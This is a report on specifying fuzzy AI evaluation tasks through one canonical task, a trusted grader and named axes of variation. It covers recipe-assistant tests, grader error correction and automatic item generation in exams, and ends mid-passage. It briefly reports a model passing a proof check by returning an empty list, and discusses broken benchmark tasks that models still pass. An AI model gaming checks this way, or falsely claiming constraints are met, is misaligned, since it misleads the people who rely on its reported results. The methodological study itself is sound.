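# Specifying hard-to-grade AI evaluation tasks with one trusted example and named axes of variation

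## Tasks that can be recognised as done well but not formally specified

An AI evaluation is a test in which people give an AI system work to do and score the result. It is made up of tasks, each with instructions, materials to work with (documents, data, perhaps a computer) and a grader, the procedure that scores an attempt. Definitions of a task vary a little. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a task has at least a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The grader can be a program, a person, or a language model following written instructions. Those instructions are often a rubric, a list of criteria that the grader scores separately. The pass rate is the share of attempts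 that the grader accepts.

For some tasks, an author can write out the grader's rule in full. Sorting a list is a standard example. *Loop invariants* (2012), a study of conditions for proving programs correct, gives two requirements. The output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements, each the same number of times. It must also be in order, with a[i] ≤ a[i+1] at every position i except the last. A tester can run the program on a few thousand random lists and check both requirements each time, without considering how the program works.

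If a specification for sorting doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A similar failure occurred in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), where language models wrote programs together with machine-checked proofs. One specification, meant to demand a sorted list without duplicates, required that a number be in the output if and only if it was in the input and occurred once in the output. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. When the output is empty, both sides of the condition are false for every number, so the condition holds. Anyone who ran the program on a non-empty list would see the mistake at once, and the specification is easy to fix by stating the condition about duplicates separately.

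Suppose a company is four weeks into an eight-week trial of a shorter sign-up form. Sign-ups are 2 per cent higher with the new form, but the confidence interval runs from −1 to +5 per cent. The director writes: "One page, please. Do we carry on?" The materials are the weekly results, the original test plan and a note on what the trial costs. An experienced analyst could read ten memos answering the director and easily pick out the good ones, but could not write a rule beforehand that accepts all the good memos and no others. Writing the memo is a less verifiable, or fuzzy, task, meaning one that is hard to grade because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether anyone has met the goal. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) uses "ill-defined" for much the same class, in which judging success depends on interpretation or some unstated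 preference.

### An unclear goal and a goal that is hard to check

The director's message does not make clear what the memo is for. It might serve to protect revenue, to learn whether short forms work, or to give the director something to show the board, and a memo that is excellent for one purpose may be poor for another. Anthropic's guide similarly notes that research reports need different standards of completeness for a market scan than for due diligence on an acquisition.

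Suppose the director clears this up and asks for whichever recommendation brings the most profit over the next year. Nobody can grade the memo this afternoon, and waiting a year wouldn't fully settle the grade, because the company would see the results of only the course it took. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists universal agreement about what a good solution is and fast checking as separate properties that make a task easy to train on. Wei's example of slow checking is a novel diet. It takes a moment to propose "Eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

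The two problems also have different remedies, and the memo needs both. Time, evidence and work done in advance help when a goal is hard to check. Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of test cases makes checking quick for everyone who comes later. None of these helps when the goal is unclear, because someone still has to decide what they want.

### The two-expert test

Bercovich, who reviews submissions to the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, gives a rough test in *Good Benchmarks* (2026) of whether a task is well specified. Two experts read the task description and each writes a grader. If the description is good enough, any solution that passes one grader would also pass the other. Sorting meets this standard easily, because the two graders would accept the same programs despite testing them on different lists.

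Two experts could write different graders for the memo. A statistician might require it to say that the interval includes zero and to hold to the planned eight weeks. A product manager might require it to weigh the cost of four more weeks against the likely gain, and reject any memo that gives no figure for this. "Continue, because the data cannot yet distinguish a gain from a loss" would then pass the statistician's grader and fail the manager's. Only the manager's grader would pass "Stop now and adopt the new form, since the worst likely loss is smaller than the cost of finding out." Neither expert has misread the message. Telling the writer to state the interval, cite the plan and give a cost figure could make the experts agree, but it would remove most of the task, which was deciding what the director needed to know.

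An experiment in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running the test on work of this kind. Three annotators trained in grading business cases each wrote a rubric for the same ten questions and then scored the same model-written answers, without seeing one another's criteria. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer's scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The sample of ten answers is small, but if anything the setting favoured agreement, because all three annotators had the instructor's own solution, which readers of the director's memo would not have.

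Anthropic's guide has a similar-sounding rule, that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task. This can be a much weaker requirement if the experts share a rubric. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts applied one rubric to each piece of work and agreed on 99.8% of the individual verdicts. Its criteria were factual (computed values, tolerances, required fields), which explains much of the agreement, so the contrast with the business cases isn't due to the shared rubric alone. Still, other evidence suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how the grader is written. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), one model independently wrote three rubrics for each coding task. The rubrics were almost identical in average length, yet scores for the same piece of code varied about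 four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgements under a single rubric. High agreement under a shared rubric therefore shows that people can apply it consistently, but not that its criteria are the right ones.

### Rejecting subjective tasks, and what tests leave unsettled

Bercovich advises rejecting tasks whose grading is subjective, such as "make this game more fun". Bercovich's earlier guideline, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), notes that the rules for the third version of Terminal-Bench allow a language model as grader only in rare cases, and only if the task's author can show that it essentially never errs. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave similar advice in *Desiderata*, its older guidance for task writers. It suggested replacing "create a video game that humans can play", which someone would have to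 score by hand, with a payment system that automatic tests could check.

This is sensible for a public benchmark, because strangers have to be able to rerun it and get the same answer, and it would lose its credibility if its grader were disputed. But testing whether models can build a payment system doesn't show whether they can make games. Patel and colleagues say that the analytical work of white-collar professionals remains poorly measured, especially where success is hard to define, and others argue that benchmarks undersample fuzzy work in general. Such work can still be measured. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared unlabelled pieces of professional work from their own occupations and agreed with one another 71% of the time. That is well short of what Bercovich asks for, and each comparison took over an hour, but the agreement rate shows how noisy the measurement is.

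Limiting a test to what a program can check also risks measuring something other than what was intended. Zhou and Shbita tried a baseline that ignores its instructions and always prints the same few letters. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that mostly checks format, compared with 19.72 for the early language model GPT-2.

The largest demonstration that tests do not guarantee a sound specification comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark built from the history of real software projects. A model receives a description of a feature and must write code that passes the feature's tests without breaking anything else. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In July it published an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic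 filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final call, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In another, software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, but this leaves out any faults in tasks the filter didn't flag, because neither review covered them.

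OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups:

- overly strict tests, which insist on details of implementation that the prompt never mentions;
- underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce;
- low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work through;
- misleading prompts, which point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, so lowering scores is not the faults' only effect.

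According to OpenAI, the tests are strict because programmers wrote them to validate one particular change, not to define what any acceptable change would do. Bercovich describes the same fault in purpose-built tasks, where an author starts with one solution and writes a grader to fit it. One Terminal-Bench task asked for file permissions that would let only certain people perform certain operations. Some of its tests tried the operations, which is fair, but others inspected the permission settings directly, although different settings might have achieved the same result. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 grader verdicts on automatically built coding tasks and called five of them wrong. All five were rejections, on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the original programmers' change.

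A low pass rate does not show which tasks have such faults. According to Anthropic's guide, a pass rate of zero over many attempts most often means the task is broken. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), however, 125 candidate tasks had no honest pass, and inspection found that 78 of them were valid and had a working solution. The other 47 needed repair or exclusion, or stayed unresolved.

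### Specifying by example and by axes

A specification is anything that lets a task writer, human or model, determine which tasks belong to an evaluation and how to grade them. For sorting, it can be a formula. For the memo, one can try to build it from a canonical task, a trusted grader, named axes of variation, and a model that writes new tasks.

The canonical task is one fully worked case, here the sign-up memo with all its files. It shows the generator (the model that writes new tasks) many details that the author would never think to describe, such as how messy the results are, how curt the director is, and how much of the material is irrelevant. The trusted grader shows what counts as good work. If one of its criteria concerns the confidence interval, then the interval matters, even if it takes up little space in the files. The grader is trusted in the sense that the authors have tried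 it on real attempts and stand by its verdicts. This is a narrower claim than passing the two-expert test would support, since another expert might have written a different grader, and the scores measure success by these authors' standard.

The canonical task and its grader don't show how far a new task may depart from the original. A generator that receives only the canonical task, as a few-shot example (a worked example placed in the prompt), has to guess which of its features matter. It may write fifty memo tasks about sign-up forms, all set at week four with an unclear result, so that a model that always recommends carrying on could pass every one. Or it may keep the scenario but ask for a summary of the trial, which the grader was never meant to score. A second example would only partly help. It would show the generator some features that may change, but the generator still couldn't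 tell whether the features shared by both examples are required or coincidental.

An axis of variation settles this by naming a feature that may change and listing its permitted values. Everything unnamed stays the same. The task space is the set of all tasks the axes allow, and a variant is a task made by changing the canonical task along one or more axes. The generator fills in the details. For example, if it is told that the trial now concerns delivery notices and that one week's data contain a logging error, it has to invent results, a plan and a cost note that are consistent with each other, which a template with blanks could hardly do.

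A surface axis changes how a task looks but not what a good answer is. A substantive axis changes what a good answer is, or how hard it is to reach, so that the grader may have to change with it. For the memo, the author might choose these:

| Axis | Permitted values | Kind | What happens to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the trial | sign-up form, delivery notice, help page | Surface | Nothing |
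| Form of the results | table, email thread | Surface | Nothing |
| Estimated effect | clearly positive, unclear, clearly negative | Substantive | A different recommendation may earn credit |
| Cost of another week | trivial, more than the likely gain | Substantive | A different recommendation may earn credit |
| Fault in the data | none, a logging error in one week | Substantive | A new criterion: the memo must find the error |

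That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 tasks, one of them canonical. The axes interact. For example, cost may be decisive when the effect is unclear but hardly matter when the new form is plainly doing harm. An author who adjusts the grader one axis at a time can therefore still get the combinations wrong.

Whether an axis is surface or substantive also depends on its permitted values. If the evaluator added "dose of a medicine" to the subjects in the first row, the axis would no longer be a surface one, because a good memo would have to consider the patients. Varying a surface axis doesn't change the right answer, but models may still do worse. Zhou and Shbita cite work in which IFEval scores fell by up to 61.8% when researchers reworded or reordered the instructions. Such a drop is evidence about the model, provided that the generator left the substance unchanged.

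The practice has no settled name. People who test AI products tend to say "dimensions" for what this report calls axes, and educational testers call a question with replaceable parts an "item model". "Seed" usually means whatever a generator starts from, such as an example, a description or a group of settings. METR asked its contributors for families of similar tasks at different levels of difficulty, and suggested making a hard task easier by giving more guidance or a partial solution. This amounts to a worked task and one substantive axis, though people write the variants and METR prefers automatic scoring throughout.

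## A recipe assistant: from one trusted test case to a grid of variants

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a course on testing AI products, and one of their running examples is a recipe assistant, a chatbot that suggests dishes. Husain, writing as hamelsmu, in *Generating Synthetic Data for LLM Evaluation* (2025), gave it three dimensions, or axes:

- recipe type, which can be a main dish, a side dish, a dessert or a snack;
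- user persona, which ranges from a beginner cook to a professional chef, with a busy parent and a fitness enthusiast as the other two;
- constraint complexity, meaning that the user sets a single constraint, multiple compatible ones, or ones that conflict.

In their procedure, the author uses the assistant for a while, guesses where it will fail, and picks dimensions related to those failures. The author then writes some combinations of values by hand, such as (dessert, busy parent, multiple constraints), and a model adds more. A second call to the model turns each combination into a query. The author discards the unusable queries, runs the rest through the assistant, reads the answers, and only then builds graders for the failures found.

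Husain and Shankar use named axes and model-written tasks, but they have no canonical task and create the grader last. The version here starts with one trusted query and its grader. It also adds a way to choose a small set of combinations and a check on whether the grader still works on queries other than the first. The other steps come from Husain and Shankar.

### One query and its grader

Suppose the canonical query is "Dinner for four tonight please, one kid can't have nuts and I've got 30 minutes." In Husain's terms it is (main dish, busy parent, multiple constraints). The grader makes three pass/fail checks, and an answer must pass all of them: the recipe contains no nuts, including in sauces and garnishes; a person can finish it in 30 minutes, including chopping; and it makes a dinner for four. Husain and Shankar recommend this arrangement in *AI Evals*, their list of questions and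 answers, because a judge that checks one narrow criterion is easier to align with human opinion than one that rates overall quality.

To test the grader, the author needs answers that a person has labelled good or bad, with enough bad ones to see whether the grader catches them. A strong model may answer such a simple query correctly almost every time. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan (2025) gets bad answers from smaller, weaker models, whose failures occur naturally. Yan distrusts the popular alternative of asking a strong model to write faulty answers on purpose, because the faults tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle.

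Early graders can miss things that a cook would spot. In an account of the course's exercises by Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, early graders for dietary rules accepted honey in vegan recipes and passed a vegan breakfast made with heavy cream. The remedy was to define each diet explicitly, add a rule about optional ingredients, and put a few difficult cases in the grader's prompt. But the human labels need checking too. Arize also counts it as a miss that the grader passed a Whole30 lunch containing unsweetened dried fruit. Whole30 is a 30-day elimination diet that rules out added sugar, not dried fruit as such, so the grader was probably right and the label wrong. Husain and Shankar want labels to come from one trusted domain expert, who has the final say. (What to do when experts disagree is a matter for the section on TASTE.)

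*AI Evals* would also object to writing the grader this early. It warns that reviewers who start with a rubric can become so busy checking its items that they overlook everything else. People also revise their idea of a good answer as they read more answers, which is known as criteria drift. An author might realise only after reading twenty dinner recipes that one which dirties five pans is no use to this parent. These are good reasons to treat the first grader as a draft until the author has read answers to the variants. The canonical task is still worth having because it gives the generator a model to follow and the author one case where the grader's mistakes are well understood.

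### Choosing the axes

*Generate Synthetic Data*, a set of instructions that Husain wrote for coding agents, recommends starting with three axes and adding another only if the answers show failures along it. Each new axis multiplies the number of combinations, and an axis unrelated to how the assistant fails adds tests without helping to find failures.

The three recipe axes affect the grader quite differently. Recipe type is close to a surface axis, since only the check for "a dinner for four" has to change. Persona matters more because the grader needs a criterion about unexplained techniques. "Finish with a beurre blanc" is a fine instruction for a professional chef but a poor one for a beginner.

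Constraint complexity is plainly a substantive axis. Going from one constraint to several only adds checks of the same kind, but conflicting constraints change what a good answer is. Suppose a fitness enthusiast asks for a dessert with at least 60 grams of protein and under 200 calories. Protein has about four calories per gram, so 60 grams alone provides about 240, and no such dessert is possible. In a good answer, the assistant says so and offers the closest recipe it can, or asks which limit matters more. The canonical grader requires the recipe to meet every constraint, so it would reject that answer. If it doesn't check the stated nutrition figures, it can pass only answers with false ones.

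### Forty-eight combinations, or sixteen

The axes give 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, advise writing 20 by hand before using a model, because this teaches the person writing them what the problem looks like. A model can then extend the list. Husain gives it the axes with their permitted values and asks for ten random combinations without duplicates.

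With only 48 combinations, a short program could list them all, and a model could filter the list. Husain and Shankar prefer this when most combinations make sense, because it guarantees that rare cases appear. When many combinations are invalid, they suggest asking the model for combinations directly. The results are more realistic but tend to be generic. Arize's version of the exercise samples from the hundreds of possible combinations of dietary restriction, cuisine, meal type and skill level.

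Husain's earlier guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, sets the minimum at examples of every combination. If an expert has to read each answer, a smaller set may be all that the author can afford. Software testers often settle for pair coverage, in which every value on each axis appears at least once with every value on every other axis. There are 16 pairs of recipe type and persona, and a query can contain only one of them, so at least 16 queries are necessary. Sixteen are also enough:

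| | Beginner cook | Busy parent | Fitness enthusiast | Professional chef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dish | single | multiple | conflicting | conflicting |
| Dessert | multiple | conflicting | conflicting | single |
| Snack | conflicting | conflicting | single | multiple |
| Side dish | conflicting | single | multiple | conflicting |

Every row and every column contains all three kinds of constraint, so the grid covers all 12 pairs of recipe type and constraint and all 12 pairs of persona and constraint. With the 16 pairs of recipe type and persona, that makes 40. The four cells on the diagonal from top right to bottom left could have held any kind of constraint without losing a pair. They hold conflicting constraints because the assistant seems most likely to fail there. An author who writes these 16 by hand has four left of the recommended 20. The grid already includes the canonical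 combination, a main dish for a busy parent with multiple constraints, so the author doesn't need to use any of the four for it.

All four spare combinations can therefore go to suspected failures, which is useful because pair coverage leaves out 32 of the 48 combinations. Suppose the assistant fails only when a beginner asks for a dessert with conflicting constraints, because it resolves the conflict with a technique that no beginner could manage. The grid includes every pair of these three conditions but never all three in one query, so it would miss the failure. The grid includes half of the 16 combinations with conflicting constraints and only a quarter of the others.

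Pair coverage has other limits. Each pair of recipe type and persona appears only once, so the grid has an even chance of missing a pair that the assistant fails half the time. Each query also contains three pairs, so when a query fails, the author has to run neighbouring combinations to find out which pair, if any, is responsible.

### Writing the queries and discarding some

Husain and Shankar use a separate prompt to turn combinations into queries, because a model that writes both at once repeats its phrasing. The prompt describes the assistant, gives one combination, and includes one of the author's hand-written queries as an example. The canonical query is the natural choice for that example.

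In their own illustration, the combination (vegan, Italian, multi-step) becomes a request for a "dairy-free lasagna recipe" that the user can make a day ahead. The request sounds realistic, but a dairy-free lasagna can contain beef. A grader working from the combination would fail a beef lasagna even though the user never ruled out meat, while one working from the query would pass it, and the test would no longer be about vegan food. Husain's instructions tell the author to discard queries that are awkward, nearly identical to others, or inconsistent with their combination, but this mismatch is easy to miss.

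Discarding impossible combinations takes some care. None of Husain's 48 is impossible, since even a professional chef may well want a snack. If the author added axes for main ingredient and diet, (beef, vegan) might have to go, unless the point was to see how the assistant handles a confused request. A request that nobody would make is useless as a test, but the author may want some that nobody could satisfy. A model told to remove "impossible" queries could easily delete the 16 combinations with conflicting constraints, which make up a third of the task space. Deleting any query from the grid of 16 also loses a pair, so the author has to replace it.

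### How many answers to read and label

Husain suggests starting with about 100 queries, enough to give each of the 48 combinations two wordings. The author runs them through the whole product and keeps a trace, or full record of the session, for each one. Because variants of one task are not independent measurements, the author learns less from 100 of them than from 100 unrelated queries.

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise reading at least the first 30 traces without help from a model, because its guesses could bias the reader. An agent can then search the rest for similar problems, while the author accepts or rejects each suggestion. They recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and stopping when new ones no longer reveal a new kind of failure or change the description of an old one, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation.

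Thirty traces are too few to stop at. If a failure affects 3% of traces and the author reads a random sample, the chance of missing it is 0.97³⁰, or 40%, after 30 traces and about 5% after 100. If a failure affects 1% of traces, the chance of missing it is still 37% after 100. Saturation is therefore weak evidence that no rare failures remain, and for a nut allergy a rare failure could be the one that matters most.

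Graders need more labels, and Husain and Shankar ask for 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure that a language model is to judge. Between 10% and 20% may go into the grader's prompt, 40% to 45% are for revising it, and the rest stay unseen until one final test. They would also like 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in each of the two larger sets. This requires at least 134 labels, more than the low end of their range, because the revision set needs at least 60 examples and holds at most 45% of the total.

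*Validate Evaluator*, from the same collection of agent instructions, says the grader should accept over 90% of good answers and reject over 90% of bad ones. Yan thinks human performance is the fairer standard, because annotators rarely reach 90% themselves and can miss as many as half of the defects once they tire. But if the labels are that poor, a grader's agreement with them doesn't mean much, which is an argument for collecting fewer labels and taking more care over each.

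### The same grader on a different query

Suppose that, on queries with one constraint or several compatible ones, the grader accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. If 60 of every 100 answers from the assistant are good, the grader accepts 54 of those and 8 of the 40 bad ones. The measured pass rate is 62%, two points too high, because the 8 bad answers it accepts nearly offset the 6 good ones it rejects.

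When constraints conflict, many bad answers are recipes that confidently claim to satisfy all of them. Suppose the grader rejects only half of the bad answers. It still accepts 54 good answers but now also accepts 20 bad ones, so the score is 74% even though the answers are no better. Someone comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that the assistant is better at handling conflicts.

If the author knows the grader's error rates, there is a standard correction. Write p for the pass rate that the grader reports, q₁ for the share of good answers it accepts and q₀ for the share of bad answers it rejects. If θ is the true pass rate, then p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

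θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from Rogan and Gladen's (1978) work on diagnostic tests. The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, meaning that the grader does better than chance. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar count the presence of an error as the "positive" result, so their true positive rate is q₀ here, not q₁.

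The correction works only with the right error rates:

| Queries | True pass rate | Grader's reading | Corrected with the rates for compatible constraints | Corrected with the rates for conflicting constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible constraints | 60% | 62% | 60% | not applicable |
| Conflicting constraints, equally good answers | 60% | 74% | 77% | 60% |
| Conflicting constraints, worse answers | 40% | 66% | 66% | 40% |

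In the middle row, borrowing the wrong rates moves the estimate further from the truth. In the bottom row, the assistant appears four points better even though it is 20 points worse at conflicts.

Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the share of good answers changes between the labelled set and the test. But they assume that the grader's error rates on good answers and on bad answers are the same in both, and a substantive axis can break that assumption. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for each group of cases, correcting within each group, and then averaging. For the recipe assistant, this means labelling some answers at every level of constraint complexity. These labels are unavoidable because, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out, even measuring how much a grader's accuracy has changed on a new kind of task takes labels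 from that task.

A grader's error rates can also shift when the tasks stay the same but the system under test changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) measured each grader's error rates on one AI agent and used them to correct its scores for another. The average error in comparisons between agents rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one in 58.3% of cases. Because that experiment changed the agent, it doesn't directly show what happens when the task varies along an axis. But the general problem is the same in both situations, since a single correction carried over from elsewhere can be invalid when error rates vary with the features of a case. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier statistical work on this problem.

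Even with the right rates, correction makes the estimate less precise. With 100 graded answers, plus 50 good and 50 bad labelled ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 60% for compatible constraints a 95% margin of about 17 points either way, against 9 or 10 for the uncorrected reading. For conflicting constraints the margin is about 28 points. It would be better to fix the grader, here by adding a criterion that the answer must recognise the conflict, and to use correction only for whatever error remains.

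### Whether named attributes help

Specifying axes is worth the effort only if it produces better tests than a plain request would. Repeating a plain request can produce many near-duplicates. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes asking a model for five exam questions, clearing the conversation, and repeating this 200 times. The first 30 batches were varied, but 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches nearly duplicated questions from the first 50.

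The best-known comparison is an older one, from *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023). Yu, Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write examples for training text classifiers on four datasets: news articles, product reviews, and posts from two websites. The plain prompt asked only for a text on a given topic. Their method, AttrPrompt, also specified attributes such as subtopic, length, style and location, with values drawn at random. ChatGPT proposed the attributes and their values, and people chose among them.

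Classifiers trained on the AttrPrompt texts were 6 to 10 points more accurate than those trained on the plain prompt's texts, and matched their results with 5% of the query budget. The plain prompt's news articles also had a strong regional slant, with 68% about North America and under 1% about Africa by an automatic count. Variety itself seems to have mattered, because the classifier did much worse when Yu and colleagues used only the best value of each attribute than when they combined values at random.

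Diversity improved less uniformly. Among news articles on the same topic, average similarity fell from 0.568 to 0.474, compared with 0.358 for real articles. Across the whole news set, average similarity rose slightly, from 0.135 to 0.182, perhaps because articles on different topics now shared styles and locations.

Some of the subtopics ChatGPT proposed fit two topics. For example, an article on how tariffs affect manufacturers could belong under "economy" or "international business". This matters for substantive axes because such a value changes the right label while the recorded label stays the same. Filtering these values out raised accuracy on the product reviews from 61.7% to 66.1%, about half of AttrPrompt's total gain there.

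The plain prompt contained no examples, so the main comparison doesn't show whether attributes add anything to few-shot prompting. Yu and colleagues came closer to testing this in a smaller experiment, where they added attributes to ProGen, a method that already puts examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 66.4% on the product reviews and by about four points on news.

More recent work supports this, with a qualification. In *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025), a language model recombines and mutates the attributes of texts as if they were genes. The resulting texts were more varied in wording and meaning, and adding them to real data improved classifiers, especially where some classes had few examples. But *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) notes that attribute-based data still varies less than real data,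 and proposes asking for several items in one prompt. Similarly, when Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) need many items from one combination in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, they have the model write several prompts together and keep only some, because prompts written separately become similar. An author who wants two wordings of each recipe combination could ask for five and keep the two that differ most.

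These experiments mostly judge generated text by how well it trains a classifier. For an evaluation, it would be more useful to count how many distinct failures a hundred queries reveal. Husain and Shankar claim that dimensions produce far better test data, but they base this on their experience with clients and students, not on such a count. The results on repetition and regional slant apply more readily to evaluations, since a test set full of near-identical queries will miss failures.

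### Axes from imagination and axes from use

An author can name only the axes that come to mind. Using a model to propose axes helps a little, but models have blind spots too. Davidson and colleagues use a model to expand each factor into a tree of increasingly specific values, and they warn that every expansion may miss a branch. For example, a dataset about cats might leave out big wild cats. A second call to the model checks the list and fills gaps, but the model's blind spots limit this step too.

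Husain and Shankar largely accept the objection. In *AI Evals* they advise writing graders for errors people have found, not errors they imagine, and warn against building a huge matrix of every conceivable type of query. Their dimensions are meant for starting the search for failures when there are few real users, or for probing a known failure that is rare in real data. Even then, Husain wants the author to first use the product extensively or watch two or three other people use it.

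One of Arize's starter queries, "I have chicken and rice, what can I cook", shows how quickly this can help. The user starts from ingredients rather than a type of dish, and none of Husain's three axes captures that difference. All 48 combinations could produce requests for a type of dish, so the test might never require the assistant to work from ingredients the user already has.

Real queries are also the only way to learn how often each case occurs. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 90% of queries with compatible constraints and 40% of those with conflicting ones. On the grid of 16, where half the queries conflict, its expected pass rate is 65%. If only one real query in twenty contains a conflict, the pass rate for users would be 87.5%. The grid's pass rate therefore doesn't estimate what users experience, and Husain and Shankar say that synthetic data cannot show how common a failure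 is.

Once real queries arrive, Husain advises teams to group them by how they differ, sample from every group, and add invented queries to groups with few real ones. *AI Evals* adds that every batch should include some randomly chosen traces, because a targeted search favours failures the team already knows about. Husain and Shankar typically see teams repeat the review every two to four weeks, with at least 100 new traces each time.

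For some products, invented queries are a poor substitute for real ones even at the start. *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) lists specialised documents such as medical records, languages with little training data, groups of users whom models misrepresent, and any field where nobody can judge whether an example is realistic. A general recipe assistant mostly avoids these problems, but one for people with kidney disease would not, because its author would need a dietitian to say which combinations of restrictions patients really have and which answers are safe.

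## Educational testing: one parent question and the variants written from it

Makers of school, university and professional exams were using much of this method long before language models existed. In automatic item generation ("item" means a question), they take a question they trust, called the parent, and turn it into an item model, a template in which some words and numbers can be replaced. A computer then fills the template with permitted values. The parent is the canonical task, its answer key is the grader, and the replaceable elements are the axes. Usually no language model is involved, and the tasks are not fuzzy, because grading against a multiple-choice key requires no judgment. But testers have given such variants to thousands of people, so we can see from their data how often a supposedly harmless change alters the task.

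Test developers write variants from a parent question mostly to save money. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite estimates that a 40-question computer-adaptive exam held twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and that each costs $1,500 to $2,500 to write by hand. A bank of 2,000 would therefore cost $3 million to $5 million, and developers have to keep replenishing it because questions leak.

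### From a parent question to an item model

In *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) made item models from 147 mathematics questions in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. In one parent question, 1 centimetre on a map represents 30 kilometres. The candidate compares the map distance between two cities 2,000 kilometres apart with 60 centimetres and says which is greater. The map distance is greater, at about 66.7 centimetres.

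The item model lets the scale be 30, 60 or 90, the distance 2,000 or 4,000, and the units metric or imperial. The program calculates the length, which is 60 centimetres in the parent question, by dividing the distance by the scale and rounding down to a multiple of ten. This keeps the second quantity smaller and the answer key the same.

This gives 12 questions. In ten of them, the first quantity is 11% larger than the second. In the other two, where the distance is 4,000 and the scale 30, the candidate has to compare 133.3 with 130, a difference of under 3%. Someone who estimates could easily conclude that the quantities are equal, which is one of the options. The constraint therefore fixes the right answer but lets the difficulty vary. Bejar and colleagues had experienced staff write out possible questions from each model and reject models whose questions seemed to vary much in difficulty,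 but the staff accepted this model.

### Radicals and incidentals

The psychologist Sidney Irvine gave testers the terms "radicals" and "incidentals" for the two kinds of element. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines radicals as features that change a question's difficulty and incidentals as features that should not. Questions that share their radicals and differ only in incidentals are called isomorphs. Testers intend isomorphs to be interchangeable, but whether they are has to be tested with data. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) describes incidentals as characteristics "assumed not to influence" difficulty.

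Incidentals resemble surface axes, and radicals resemble substantive ones, but the two pairs of terms don't match exactly. Testers sort elements by difficulty alone, whereas a substantive axis may change only the right answer:

| Change to the question | Right answer | Difficulty | Testers' term | Kind of axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's age goes from 35 to 40, where age is irrelevant | Same | Same | Incidental | Surface |
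| 3 + 4 becomes 2 + 6 | Different | About the same | Incidental | Substantive |
| A typical symptom becomes an unusual one | Same | Harder | Radical | Substantive |
| 3 + 4 becomes 38 + 47 | Different | Harder | Radical | Substantive |

When the right answer to a sum changes, a program can compute the new answer key, but it could not do this for the director's memo. A change in difficulty alone may leave the grader valid, but it changes what the pass rate means. A model could score lower on this month's variants than on last month's only because this month's are harder.

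Testers have two ways of deciding which elements are radicals. The first, which Bejar and colleagues call strong theory, uses psychology to predict how hard each question will be. Susan Embretson did this for puzzles in which the candidate completes a matrix of shapes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* credits her 1998 work with showing that a question's design features can predict its difficulty. Strong theory works well in narrow fields like this one. Weak theory, the more common approach, starts from a question of known difficulty and relies on experience to judge what can safely change. An author who varies a fuzzy task will almost always have to use weak theory, since nobody has a theory that predicts how hard a memo is to write.

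### 256 questions about four patients

A medical item model shows how elements and constraints work together. Its parent describes a 24-year-old man with a firm, tender lump in the groin, which appeared two hours earlier as he lifted a piano, and asks for the next step. In Lai (2013), in *Developing a Framework and Demonstrating a Systematic Process*, a doctoral thesis that used the Canadian medical licensing exam as its setting, two surgeons with experience of writing exam questions explained how a candidate would solve it. They named four kinds of hernia that the question could be about, and how the signs and the right treatment differ between them:

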